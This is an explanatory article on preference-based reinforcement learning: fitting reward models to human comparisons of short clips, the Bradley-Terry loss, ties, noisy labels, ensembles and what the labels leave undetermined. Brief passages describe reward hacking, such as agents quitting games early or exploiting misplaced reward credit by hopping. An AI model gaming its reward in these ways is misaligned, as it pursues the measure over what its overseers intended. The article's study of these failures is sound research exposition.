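# Learning reward models from pairwise comparisons of trajectory segments in reinforcement learning

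## Why learn a reward from comparisons of short clips?

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train a program or robot using a person's judgements of its behaviour instead of a hand-written measure of success. In the best-known form, the person watches two video clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. Supervised learning fits a numerical reward function to several hundred or several thousand of these choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximise that reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) described this form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. The literature also calls preference-based reinforcement learning "reinforcement learning from human feedback". According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human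 Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), that label came later and now also covers learning from corrections, scores and written comments.

### Reinforcement learning and its reward

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a sequence of steps. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and lands in a new state. For a simulated two-legged walker, the state might consist of the angles and speeds of its joints, and the action of the torque at each motor. (Where the sensors reveal only part of the state, papers speak of observations instead.) A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Every action also earns a reward R(s, a), a single number. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected return, which is the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

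$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.995, the value Christiano and colleagues used for their simulated robots, a reward 100 steps away counts about 61% as much as an immediate one.

The environment determines the states, actions and transitions, but someone has to write the reward function R. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses the walker as an example. Its reward combines a bonus for surviving, a reward for moving forward and a penalty for control effort. None of these terms describes walking. If the bonus or the penalty is too large, a walker can score well by standing still. If the reward for moving forward is too large, it can score well by lurching in any way that covers ground. Someone has to find weights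 that make the intended behaviour score highest, usually by training the agent and checking how it behaves.

More generally, Kaufmann and colleagues explain that a reward given only for success is often too rare to learn from, so the designer adds rewards for things that normally accompany success. The agent may then collect the added rewards without ever succeeding, a failure known as reward hacking. Their examples include agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

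A reward for the walker is relatively easy to write because a simulator can measure forward speed. Christiano and colleagues wanted the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips and land upright each time. It was unclear to them how anyone would write a reward for that, though almost anyone can recognise a backflip. Medicine poses a different difficulty. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) relay the point that the designer of a treatment policy must assign a numerical value to the patient's death. This value is fairly arbitrary, and the designer can learn how it affects the recommended treatment only by trial and error.

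### Demonstrations, scores and comparisons

A person who cannot write the reward might still be able to demonstrate the behaviour. Imitation learning copies the demonstration directly, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstration is near-optimal, then trains on that reward. Kaufmann and colleagues list four difficulties with demonstrations: they do not in general determine the reward, they have to be good, the learner struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. The first is a weak argument for comparisons, which also leave the reward underdetermined. The second is much stronger, at least in robotics, because few people can steer a machine with many joints and a body quite unlike their own. In swarm robotics, which motivated *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012),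 the goal is defined for the swarm as a whole, so the expert can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate what it should do.

A good demonstration is very useful when one exists. Akrour and colleagues tested their comparison method against inverse reinforcement learning on two small simulated problems: choosing drug doses for a cancer patient over twelve months, and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. Inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's trajectory, found the optimal policy in its second iteration on the cancer problem and after seven iterations on average on the car problem. The comparison method took 15 iterations to catch up on both, but it needed only about fifteen yes-or-no answers and nobody who could perform the task.

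Another alternative is to ask people for numerical scores. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on control tasks where the reward varies continuously. This is the reason most often given for using comparisons, but they report it from experience, without figures. They did test whether scores would be the better choice if people could give them perfectly. A program that knew the true reward supplied either the exact total for each clip or only which of two clips had the higher total, and they fitted a reward model to each kind of label. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, which is a little surprising because two exact totals contain the comparison and more. Their explanation is that rewards on these tasks vary so much in scale that predicting the totals becomes a hard regression problem,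 which comparisons smooth out. On the Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

Comparisons also require less expertise from the person. According to Akrour and colleagues (2014), attaching a reward to every state takes the most expertise, followed by demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's attempt, and finally ranking two attempts. They thought people would still make ranking mistakes early in training, when both attempts tend to look equally hopeless, and late in training, when both look good. In their simulations on a small grid world, a simulated user made more mistakes when the learner underestimated the user's reliability, whatever the user's real competence. A learner that trusted the answers improved faster, and so produced pairs that were easier to tell apart.

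### How much behaviour to show

A comparison can cover a whole trajectory, meaning a complete run of the agent, a single frame, or something in between. When people compare whole trajectories, it is unclear which part of the run decided their answer. Akrour and colleagues used whole trajectories in 2012 and acknowledged that an expert may like or dislike a run because of some fragment of it. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues imagined a robot asking its user whether the trouble was "my dancing or my running". They also thought that long demonstrations raise the chance of a mistaken ranking.

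When Christiano and colleagues replaced clips with single frames on the simulated robots, they would have needed significantly more comparisons to match their original results. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Raters took a while to work out what they were looking at in very short clips, but beyond a certain length, the time to answer grew roughly in line with the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues therefore aimed for the shortest clip in that linear range, which was between one and two seconds long. Raters took three to five seconds on average to compare clips of that length.

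At that rate, 700 answers take between 35 minutes and an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work on whole trajectories, using less than ten times as much human time. The human time in the earlier work is partly hypothetical, because programs standing in for people gave most of the answers.

One drawback of clips is that two cut from different runs usually begin in different states, so one may show a robot already striding and the other a robot on its back. The paid raters therefore had written instructions to choose the clip "in which better things happen", to consider only events they actually saw, and, for the Atari games, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. For the Hopper's ordinary running task, they were told to look first at how far the robot's centre moved to the right and to use its height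 as the tiebreaker.

A video also doesn't show everything a reward can depend on. The standard versions of these robot tasks penalise large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. Comparisons of video clips therefore cannot convey the effort penalty in the walker's hand-written reward.

### The loop

A person could in principle act as the reward function, rating everything the agent does as it happens. Deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy, rules this out, because an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The reward model exists to stand in for the person during all the behaviour that nobody watches. In the 2017 experiments people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The method of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes side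 by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to collect more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips from those trajectories and sends them to a person, who picks one, calls them equally good, or answers "can't tell". It discards the "can't tell" answers.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the answers collected so far, on the assumption that a clip's chance of being the preferred one rises with the sum of the rewards inside it. The updated model goes back to the first process.

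The three processes run in parallel, so the agent keeps practising while the rater thinks, and the rater always sees fairly recent behaviour. Recent clips matter for a task like the backflip, because an untrained Hopper does nothing resembling a flip. The rater can only prefer whichever clip comes slightly closer, and the next clips then come from a slightly better policy. The Hopper learned to backflip from 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in less than an hour.

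### Before 2017

Most of these ingredients are older. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to two groups that arrived at it independently in 2011. One group, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, tested the idea in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) on a single robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. An expert ranked the agent's demonstrated behaviours, and the agent used the rankings to search for a better policy. The other group, which included Weiwei Cheng and Johannes Fürnkranz, ranked actions. In a given state, their method tried each action, followed the current policy to the end, and ranked the actions by the results. The method did not query an expert during training and still relied on a known reward to rank the actions.

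The 2012 method of Akrour and colleagues used the same kind of loop as the later one. The agent shows a new trajectory, the expert declares it better or worse than the best so far, and the program updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and picks the next policy to show. To model those preferences, the program grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, described each trajectory by the fraction of time spent in each cluster, and scored it with a weighted sum of those fractions. Christiano and colleagues later described the features in this line of work as hand-coded. That description fits the 2014 pole-balancing experiment, which used nine bell-shaped features laid over the state space, better than it fits the automatic clusters of 2012. A more serious restriction in both was that the score had to be linear in a modest set of features, and a poor set slowed learning.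 In 2014 Akrour and colleagues needed only two answers for the pole, which had better features, but about 30 for a grid world of only 25 states, which they attributed to features that ignored which states were adjacent.

Short clips came from another 2012 paper, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, in which Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had an expert compare two brief runs that began in the same state. In most of their tasks a run lasted only ten or twenty steps. Sharing a starting state makes the comparison cleaner, because any difference between the runs comes from the policies and from chance. But it requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and some prior idea of which states are worth choosing. In their bicycle task, most starting states lead to a fall under any policy, so they used only states close to balance. They assumed that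 the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the run that looks more like it, and they searched for the policy that best explained the answers, without inferring a reward. In their experiments the expert was a program that knew the target policy.

Christiano and colleagues took the overall approach from Akrour's group and the type of question from Wilson's, and removed assumptions that had limited both to small problems. They replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which worked from screen images for the Atari games. Clips could begin in whatever state the agent was in, with no resets. This matters in a high-dimensional task because the agent is unlikely ever to be able to reach a state picked at random. Most of the human answers came from contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. The earlier methods had handled continuous problems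 with about four degrees of freedom, while the simulated robots of 2017 had dozens. The new method also needed far more answers. It used 700 human comparisons for a simulated robot and 5,500 for an Atari game, while the 2012 method of Akrour and colleagues needed a couple of dozen for much smaller problems.

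## How do comparisons become a reward function?

A preference label records which of two clips a person chose, but not how good either clip was or which moment decided the choice. To infer rewards from these labels, Christiano and colleagues treat the reward as a hidden quantity underlying the person's choices. They assume a formula for the probability of each choice under any candidate reward function, then search for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

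### The probability of choosing a clip

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. To apply this to clips, Christiano and colleagues have a neural network predict a reward r̂(s, a) for every step, and they add up the predictions over the clip:

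$$S(A) = \sum_{t} \hat{r}(s_t^A, a_t^A)$$

This sum is the clip's score. Its exponential serves as the clip's strength, so the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{S(A)}}{e^{S(A)} + e^{S(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(A) - S(B))}}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^{S(A)} gives the second form, which is the logistic function σ of the score difference S(A) − S(B). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and each extra unit of difference multiplies the odds in A's favour by e, about 2.7. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins.

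Suppose each clip has three steps. The network predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for clip A, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for clip B. Summing the rewards gives scores of 1.0 and 0.5. The difference is 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the model predicts about a 62% chance that the person picks A.

The score has no discount factor, so a reward at the start of the clip counts as much as one at the end. Christiano and colleagues note that this amounts to assuming the person doesn't care when things happen within the clip, and that using a discount would also have been reasonable. A later section covers the evidence on whether people choose the way the formula assumes.

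Because the score is a sum, it also depends on how finely the simulator divides time. The 1.5-second clips of simulated robots contained 15 to 60 steps, depending on the task. If one clip earns 0.1 more per step than the other, the scores differ by 1.5 over 15 steps and by 6 over 60. The predicted probability that the person prefers the higher-scoring clip is 82% in the first case and 99.8% in the second, although the person watched 1.5-second clips in both. The network can correct for this by predicting smaller rewards, but then predicted rewards from two different tasks are not on a common scale.

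### The loss and its gradient

If the answers are independent of each other, the probability of the whole set of labels is the product of the individual probabilities. Maximising that product is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms, which is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \left[\, \mu(A) \log P(A \succ B) + \mu(B) \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

Here μ is the preference label, written as two weights that add up to 1. If the person chose A, then μ(A) = 1 and μ(B) = 0, and the loss in the example is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. If the person chose B, the loss is −log 0.38, or about 0.97.

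When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, learning it from comparisons reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two items' features (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For clips, one first sums each clip's features over its steps. In this linear case, any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. A neural network can learn its own features, but it loses that guarantee.

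The gradient of the loss determines how training changes the predicted rewards. Write d for the score difference S(A) − S(B), so that P = σ(d) is the predicted probability of choosing A. For a single comparison, the derivative of the loss with respect to d simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial d} = P - \mu(A)$$

Raising any one reward in clip A by some amount raises d by the same amount, and raising any one reward in clip B lowers it by that amount. So for every step t,

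$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial \hat{r}(s_t^A, a_t^A)} = P - \mu(A), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial \hat{r}(s_t^B, a_t^B)} = \mu(A) - P$$

Neither expression depends on t. Training moves against the gradient, so a label in favour of A raises the predicted reward of every step in A by an amount proportional to 1 − P and lowers that of every step in B by the same amount. The change is large when the model gave the label a low probability and close to zero when it gave the label a high one.

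In the example, a label for A gives a gradient of magnitude 0.38 for each of the six rewards. If each reward could be adjusted independently, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise A's rewards to about 0.24, 0.54 and 0.34 and lower B's to 0.06, 0.06 and 0.26. The score difference would grow from 0.50 to 0.73, and the predicted probability from 62% to 67%. A label for B would have moved all six rewards in the opposite direction, with a larger gradient of magnitude 0.62 for each.

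Because the update pushes every step in a clip equally, a single comparison doesn't show which step led to the preference. Suppose a walker strides well for a second and then stumbles, and the person prefers the other clip. The update lowers the predicted reward of the good strides as much as it lowers the stumble's. The two separate only over many comparisons, because good strides also appear in clips that people prefer, so the pushes on them partly cancel, while stumbles appear mostly in clips that people reject. In the numerical example, the last step of both clips has a predicted reward of 0.3. If that step were the same state and action in both clips, the two pushes on it would cancel exactly.

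This works only because the rewards are not free numbers. They all come from one network with shared weights θ, and the actual update follows the gradient with respect to those weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{loss} = (P - \mu(A)) \left[ \sum_t \nabla_\theta \hat{r}(s_t^A, a_t^A) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \hat{r}(s_t^B, a_t^B) \right]$$

Changing the network's weights to raise the reward of one stride also raises it for similar strides in other clips, most of which nobody judges. For the Atari games, the network took the last four screen images as input, because a single image doesn't show which way a ball or a ship is moving.

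### Ties and "can't tell"

The two probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model add up to 1, so the model has no separate probability for a tie. Christiano and colleagues handled ties by splitting the label equally, with μ(A) = μ(B) = ½. The loss for that pair is then smallest when the two scores are equal and the predicted probability is 50%. If the person in the example had called the clips equally good, the loss would be about 0.72, and the update would push each of A's rewards down by 0.12 and each of B's up by 0.12, so a tie still provides information for training. In Atari games where points are rare, two clips often both earn nothing, and Christiano and colleagues report that ties remained useful as long as they were not too common.

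Raters were told to press "tie" if the clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand what was going on or found the clip hard to evaluate. According to the instructions for the pendulum task, raters would see many ties in which both pendulums had fallen and many "can't tells" in which a pendulum was off the side of the screen. If the program had recorded those "can't tells" as ties, the loss would have pulled the two clips' scores together. The program discarded the pairs instead, which wastes queries but doesn't add false labels to the training set.

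Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of answer in *B-Pref* with simulated teachers, which are programs that answer queries using the benchmark's own reward function. One teacher always named the clip with the higher true reward, however small the difference. Another declared a tie, recorded as a half-and-half label, when the clips' total rewards were close, and a third skipped the query when neither clip earned much. On Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot and one of the harder tasks, the teachers that declared ties or skipped queries produced better policies than the one that always gave the correct answer. This is probably because naming a winner pushes apart the scores of two clips that are practically the same.

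Evidence from elsewhere is less clear. *RENEW* (2026) compared leaving ties out with labelling them half-and-half on three small puzzle and maze tasks. The effects were small, mostly within the margin of error, and did not consistently favour either treatment. The experiment used the Bradley-Terry loss to train models that predict what happens next in an environment, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models.

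A statistically cleaner option is to give ties their own probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two models that do this, from 1967 and 1970. In the older one, by Rao and Kupper, a clip has to beat the other by a margin α, so the probability of choosing A is σ(d − α), the probability of choosing B is σ(−d − α), and a tie has the remaining probability. With the example's difference of d = 0.5 and a margin of α = 0.5, the probabilities are 50% for A, 27% for B and 23% for a tie. The split label probably remains common because it doesn't require estimating a margin.

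### Allowing for careless answers

The Bradley-Terry model allows for mistakes, but only when the clips are close. With a score difference of 10, it gives the contrary answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000. No rater is that reliable. The contractors could answer with the arrow keys, and a person can hit the wrong key no matter how obvious the comparison is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the probability of choosing A becomes

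$$P'(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05$$

The predicted probability can't fall below 5% or rise above 95%, so the loss on a single answer can't exceed −log 0.05, or about 3. Without the extra term, the loss has no upper limit and grows roughly in proportion to the score difference. The following table gives the loss for a label that contradicts the model's prediction, and the size of the gradient with respect to each reward in the two clips.

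| Score difference | Loss, plain | Loss, with random answers | Push, plain | Push, with random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

The random-answer term makes little difference for close pairs. For lopsided pairs, its effect on the gradient matters more than its effect on the loss. Without the term, an accidental wrong label on a lopsided pair pushes every reward in both clips as hard as possible in the wrong direction, whereas with the term that label has almost no effect.

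The drawback is that the formula reduces the influence of any label that strongly contradicts the network, whether the rater was careless or the network is confidently wrong. If the network has learned to give a high score to something the person dislikes, the labels needed to correct it also have less effect on training. This compromise is reasonable when the network is mostly right and the score differences stay moderate.

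Lee and colleagues showed that such errors matter. When a simulated teacher flipped one answer in ten, both algorithms they tested often performed poorly, although both had done fairly well with correct labels. The loss they give for these algorithms has no random-answer term, so their result doesn't show whether adding one would help. Christiano and colleagues assumed the 10% figure rather than measuring it, and they applied it to every task, including the experiments in which a program gave the answers and made no mistakes.

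### Keeping the network from overfitting

For the simulated robots, the reward network had two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 connections between those two layers alone. It was trained on 700 answers, each carrying about one bit of information. A network of this size can easily memorise its labels.

The loss makes this worse. If the current rewards already rank every pair in the data correctly, doubling them doubles every score difference and lowers the loss on every pair. In the worked example, doubling raises the probability of A from 62% to 73% and cuts the loss from 0.47 to 0.31. If the network can fit the labels perfectly, the loss has no minimum at any finite size of reward, so the predicted rewards would keep growing in size for as long as training ran.

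Christiano and colleagues countered this with an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a coefficient, to the loss. Large predictions require large weights, so at some point the penalty outweighs the gain from increasing them. They held out 1/e of the labels (about 37%) for validation and adjusted the coefficient during training to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A ratio above 1.5 indicates that the network is memorising the training labels, so the penalty should be stronger. A ratio below 1.1 suggests that the penalty is preventing the network from fitting the labels. Adjusting the coefficient suits a growing data set, because a coefficient that is right for 100 labels will usually be too strong for 5,000.

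For the Atari games they also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step, and fitted the network only to the latest 3,000 labels. This limit kept thousands of old labels from diluting the new ones, which describe the agent's current behaviour.

### Averaging three networks

The agent's reward comes from an ensemble of three networks. Christiano and colleagues trained each network on a bootstrap sample, which they made by drawing labels at random with replacement until the sample was as large as the original dataset. Some labels therefore appear several times in a sample and others not at all. With 700 labels, a sample omits about 257 on average. This is about 1/e of the labels, the same fraction that they held out for validation.

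Since the three networks learn from different samples, their errors differ, and averaging their predictions cancels part of the error. The predictions should differ more for behaviour that few or no labels cover, so the size of the difference gives a rough measure of uncertainty. The 2017 method used this measure to choose queries.

Before averaging, the program normalises each network's output separately, because two networks can predict nearly the same choices from rewards of quite different sizes. If one network's rewards were ten times as large as the others', a plain average would mostly reproduce that network. The program also rescales the rewards that the agent finally receives, to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Comparisons do not fix the reward's zero point, and the size of the raw predictions depends on the penalty and on how consistent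 the labels are, but a reinforcement learning algorithm's settings suit rewards of a particular size. The value of 0.05 let Christiano and colleagues reuse the settings that worked with the games' real rewards. After rescaling, a difference between two clips' totals no longer corresponds to a Bradley-Terry probability.

It is hard to tell how much each of these measures contributes. Christiano and colleagues write that early experiments showed them to be helpful, and they later reran the method without the ensemble and without the L2 penalty. When they removed the ensemble, they also had to choose queries at random, because the method normally picks the queries on which the networks' predictions differ most. That test therefore can't separate the benefit of averaging the networks from the benefit of choosing queries. In discussing the results, they highlight other changes, such as replacing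 clips with single frames.

### What papers of 2025 and 2026 keep

The likelihood has hardly changed. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) describes preference-based learning with the same loss, including a label split between the two trajectories. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate reward model for each user, but still uses the Bradley-Terry formula and cross-entropy for each one. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) compares the Bradley-Terry model with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends it from pairs to ranked lists. The probability of a ranking is the probability of picking its top item from the whole list, times the probability of picking the next item from the rest, and so on. For two items, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

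The engineering around the likelihood varies more. The table compares the 2017 choices with those in two newer papers, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) and *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| | Christiano and colleagues | Muslimani and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy with 10% random answers | Plain cross-entropy as the baseline, and a new loss that levels off | Plain cross-entropy |
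| Ties | Half-and-half label | Discarded | Half-and-half label |
| Reward model | Three networks, averaged | Three networks for two tasks, a weighted sum of features for the others | One network with four "experts" |
| Against overfitting | Adjustable L2 penalty, 1/e of labels held out | Early stopping | 10% of labels held out, version with the lowest validation loss kept |

Early stopping ends training once results stop improving, in this case after 50 passes through the data without progress. It also prevents the rewards from growing without limit, though less directly than a penalty does. The three networks that Muslimani and colleagues use end in a tanh function, which keeps every predicted reward between −1 and 1, so the scores of two 25-step clips can differ by at most 50.

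The random-answer term has mostly disappeared. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning*, *To Go Far* and both 2026 papers in the table omit it from the cross-entropy loss they state. The problem it addressed remains, and both papers in the table propose new solutions.

Muslimani and colleagues replace cross-entropy with a loss called Soft-TAC. For a label in favour of A, the loss is 1 − tanh(d), where d is again the difference between the scores. This equals 2σ(−2d), so apart from the scale it is the Bradley-Terry probability of the option the person didn't choose, without the logarithm. The loss never exceeds 2, and its gradient fades to zero on labels that strongly contradict the model. They prove that wrong labels don't change the best reward function, provided that each label is more likely right than wrong and some reward function fits all the correct ones. The proof holds in the limit where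 the tanh becomes a sharp step, but the experiments used an ordinary tanh.

One example compares Soft-TAC with cross-entropy on five items numbered 0 to 4, where the reward is a single weight times the item's number. Four labels correctly favour the higher item, and one wrongly favours item 2 over item 4. With Soft-TAC the weight climbed to about 2.3. With cross-entropy it rose only slightly, because the wrong label produced an opposing gradient of about 1.5, as large as that of the four correct labels combined. The cross-entropy loss for these labels is lowest at a weight of about 0.53, which still ranks the five items correctly, as any positive weight does. The smaller weight expresses lower confidence, which is appropriate when a fifth of the labels are wrong.

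The size of a weight matters when the rest of the reward is fixed. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues learned only the weight on progress along the track and left the other terms alone. Training with cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5, and training with Soft-TAC gave about 7. Both rewards agreed with the labels almost equally well, scoring 0.965 and 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the agent trained with the Soft-TAC reward averaged 271 seconds per lap and the other averaged 278. On Lunar Lander, Reacher and Hopper, where the whole reward was learned from people's judgements, Soft-TAC had the better average each time, but none of the differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. The cross-entropy baseline also lacked the random-answer term, which limits the influence of strongly contrary labels much as Soft-TAC does. These experiments therefore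 leave open whether Soft-TAC improves on the loss that Christiano and colleagues actually used.

Yuan and colleagues keep the cross-entropy loss but change the network. Their labels for simulated locomotion came from 100 crowd workers, who may have applied different standards. The new model has four subnetworks, called experts, that each predict a reward for every step, and another small network that weights the experts based on the whole clip. The clip's score is still a sum over steps, but each step's reward can now depend on earlier steps. Policies trained on the learned reward averaged 60.7 on the benchmark's normalised score with a standard network that scores each step separately, 77.4 with a single network that takes earlier steps into account, and 84.3 with the four experts. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the reward depend on earlier steps.

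Yuan and colleagues also compared their model with an adaptation of RIME, a 2024 method that deals with suspect labels one at a time. It trains three networks and leaves out labels that contradict their predictions too strongly. If the predictions give the recorded answer a probability below about 1 in 1,000 (a score difference of about 6.9), it temporarily reverses the label. When Yuan and colleagues deliberately flipped a further 30% of the labels, this filter lost less of its performance than either of the history-based models, although the four experts still had the highest score. On three of five robot-arm tasks with labels from ten people and no added errors, the filter did worse than the standard network. Yuan and colleagues think it was discarding pairs that were hard to judge, whose labels were informative and not mistaken.

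## What do the comparisons leave undetermined?

Many reward functions fit a given set of labels equally well. This is often harmless, because different reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour. It becomes a problem when two reward functions give the same label to every comparison but lead to different behaviour, because more labels of the same kind will never distinguish them.

### A constant added to every step

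Adding a constant c to the predicted reward of every step raises the score of a k-step clip by kc. If both clips in each pair have the same number of steps, this increase cancels in the difference between their scores, so the predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same.

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length. In 1,000-step episodes, for example, it raises every return by 1,000c. But many tasks end when the agent reaches a goal or fails, and in those tasks the constant can change which behaviour is best. Suppose an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Reaching the goal in 10 steps gives a return of −10 and wandering for 100 steps gives −100, so the agent does best by reaching the goal quickly. If 1.5 is added to the reward at every step, the same two runs give +5 and +50, and the agent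 does best by never reaching the goal. Both reward functions predict the same answers for every pair of equally long clips.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) report this problem in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their experiments on small grid worlds where episodes could end early, the standard reward model performed very badly without a correction, with both human and simulated labels. They use this result as one argument for a different model of how people choose, based on regret, which a later section covers.

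Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero, which fixes the constant, but the labels give no evidence that this constant is the right one. In the goal task the true reward is the same at every step, so subtracting the mean leaves zero everywhere and gives the agent no reason to reach the goal. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) penalises large rewards because its training may not converge if the constant can vary. The penalty gives the loss a single best solution, but it has a similar drawback because it favours rewards near zero whatever the task.

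The 2017 experiments avoided the problem by removing early endings. The standard robot tasks end an episode when, for example, the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues replaced this rule with a penalty for falling, which the agent had to learn from the labels. In the Atari games, they still reset the game when it ended but hid the ending from the agent, so play looked like one continuous episode.

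They found that episode endings carry information about the task even when the agent can't see the reward, and they give this as their reason, rather than the constant. If falling ends the episode and every step earns a positive reward, a robot will learn to stay upright even if no label has anything to do with falling. The constant still matters here because it determines whether the rewards are positive, and if they were negative, the same robot would learn to fall as soon as it could.

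Another remedy is to pad clips cut short by the end of an episode to full length, with the reward fixed at zero for the added steps. In the goal task, a clip that reaches the goal after 5 steps and is padded to 20 has a true score of −5, while a 20-step clip that never reaches the goal has a true score of −20. Under the shifted reward, the scores are +2.5 and +10. The two reward functions now predict opposite preferences, so a label on this pair can distinguish between them.

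### The scale of the reward

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. The labels can determine this scale only through the rater's mistakes. If a person who sees the same pair many times picks clip A 62% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model estimates a score difference of 0.5. With doubled rewards, the model would predict 73%, which doesn't match, so the rater's inconsistency sets the scale. Labels from someone with the same preferences who made fewer mistakes would produce larger rewards, and, as Knox and colleagues note, it's impossible to tell from the labels whether the rewards are larger or the rater is more consistent.

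If the rater makes no mistakes, the labels set no upper limit on the size of the learned rewards. With an error-free simulated teacher, that size therefore depends mostly on the regularisation and the length of training.

Even labels without mistakes show only which clip is better, not by how much. This is a more serious gap than not knowing the reward's overall scale. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one earns either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the win were 9 instead of 11, the risky action would be worth −0.5 and the agent should refuse it. In both cases, a rater who compares outcomes without error ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, so the labels are identical.

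If the rater sometimes makes mistakes, their frequency determines the relative sizes of rewards in principle, but measuring it often takes more labels than is realistic. If the win and the loss are worth 1.1 and −1.0, a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the win over the safe outcome 75% of the time and the safe outcome over the loss 73% of the time, which implies that the gamble is worth taking. But it would take about 4,000 answers to each question to tell those two percentages apart with reasonable confidence. With the original values of 11 and −10, the rater would make a mistake less than once in 20,000 answers, so a data set of 700 labels would almost certainly contain none.

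Even when a task involves no chance, error-free labels can fail to determine which behavior is best. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one step with a reward of −10 or in two steps with a reward of −4 each. The two-step route is better, but it would be worse if its steps had rewards of −6 each. Comparisons of single steps produce the same labels in both cases, because each step of the two-step route still has a higher reward than the one-step route. Knox and colleagues show how to construct a task like this for any fixed clip length.

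### Credit within a clip

The loss depends on a clip's rewards only through their sum, so errors that cancel within every clip don't affect it. For example, a reward model might give a walker 1 too much for every left step and 1 too little for every right step. If the walker alternates left and right steps, any clip with an even number of steps contains equally many of each, so its total reward is correct.

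The error is harmless while the walker keeps its usual gait, because it cancels out there too. But if the walker can hop on its left foot, it may collect an extra reward of 1 at every step. Labels on clips of hopping would correct the error, if the data include any.

More generally, clips of k steps provide no information about any pattern of rewards that repeats every k steps along a run, because every clip contains one full cycle. A constant is the simplest such pattern. Using 15-step clips in some queries and 16-step clips in others would rule out all of these patterns except the constant. Single-step clips would too, but Christiano and colleagues found such clips required significantly more comparisons.

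*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how misplaced credit can mislead an agent. The agent starts in one of two states, passes through one of two middle states and finishes in one of two end states. The labels compare four complete routes. In the example, the reward model overestimates one of the second steps, giving it 3 instead of 2. If the model undervalued the first step of the same route by 1, the route's total would still be right. But an agent that starts from the other state can reach the overvalued step through a different first step. This combined route, which is not in the data, has the highest predicted total, although another route is better.

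### Potential-based shaping

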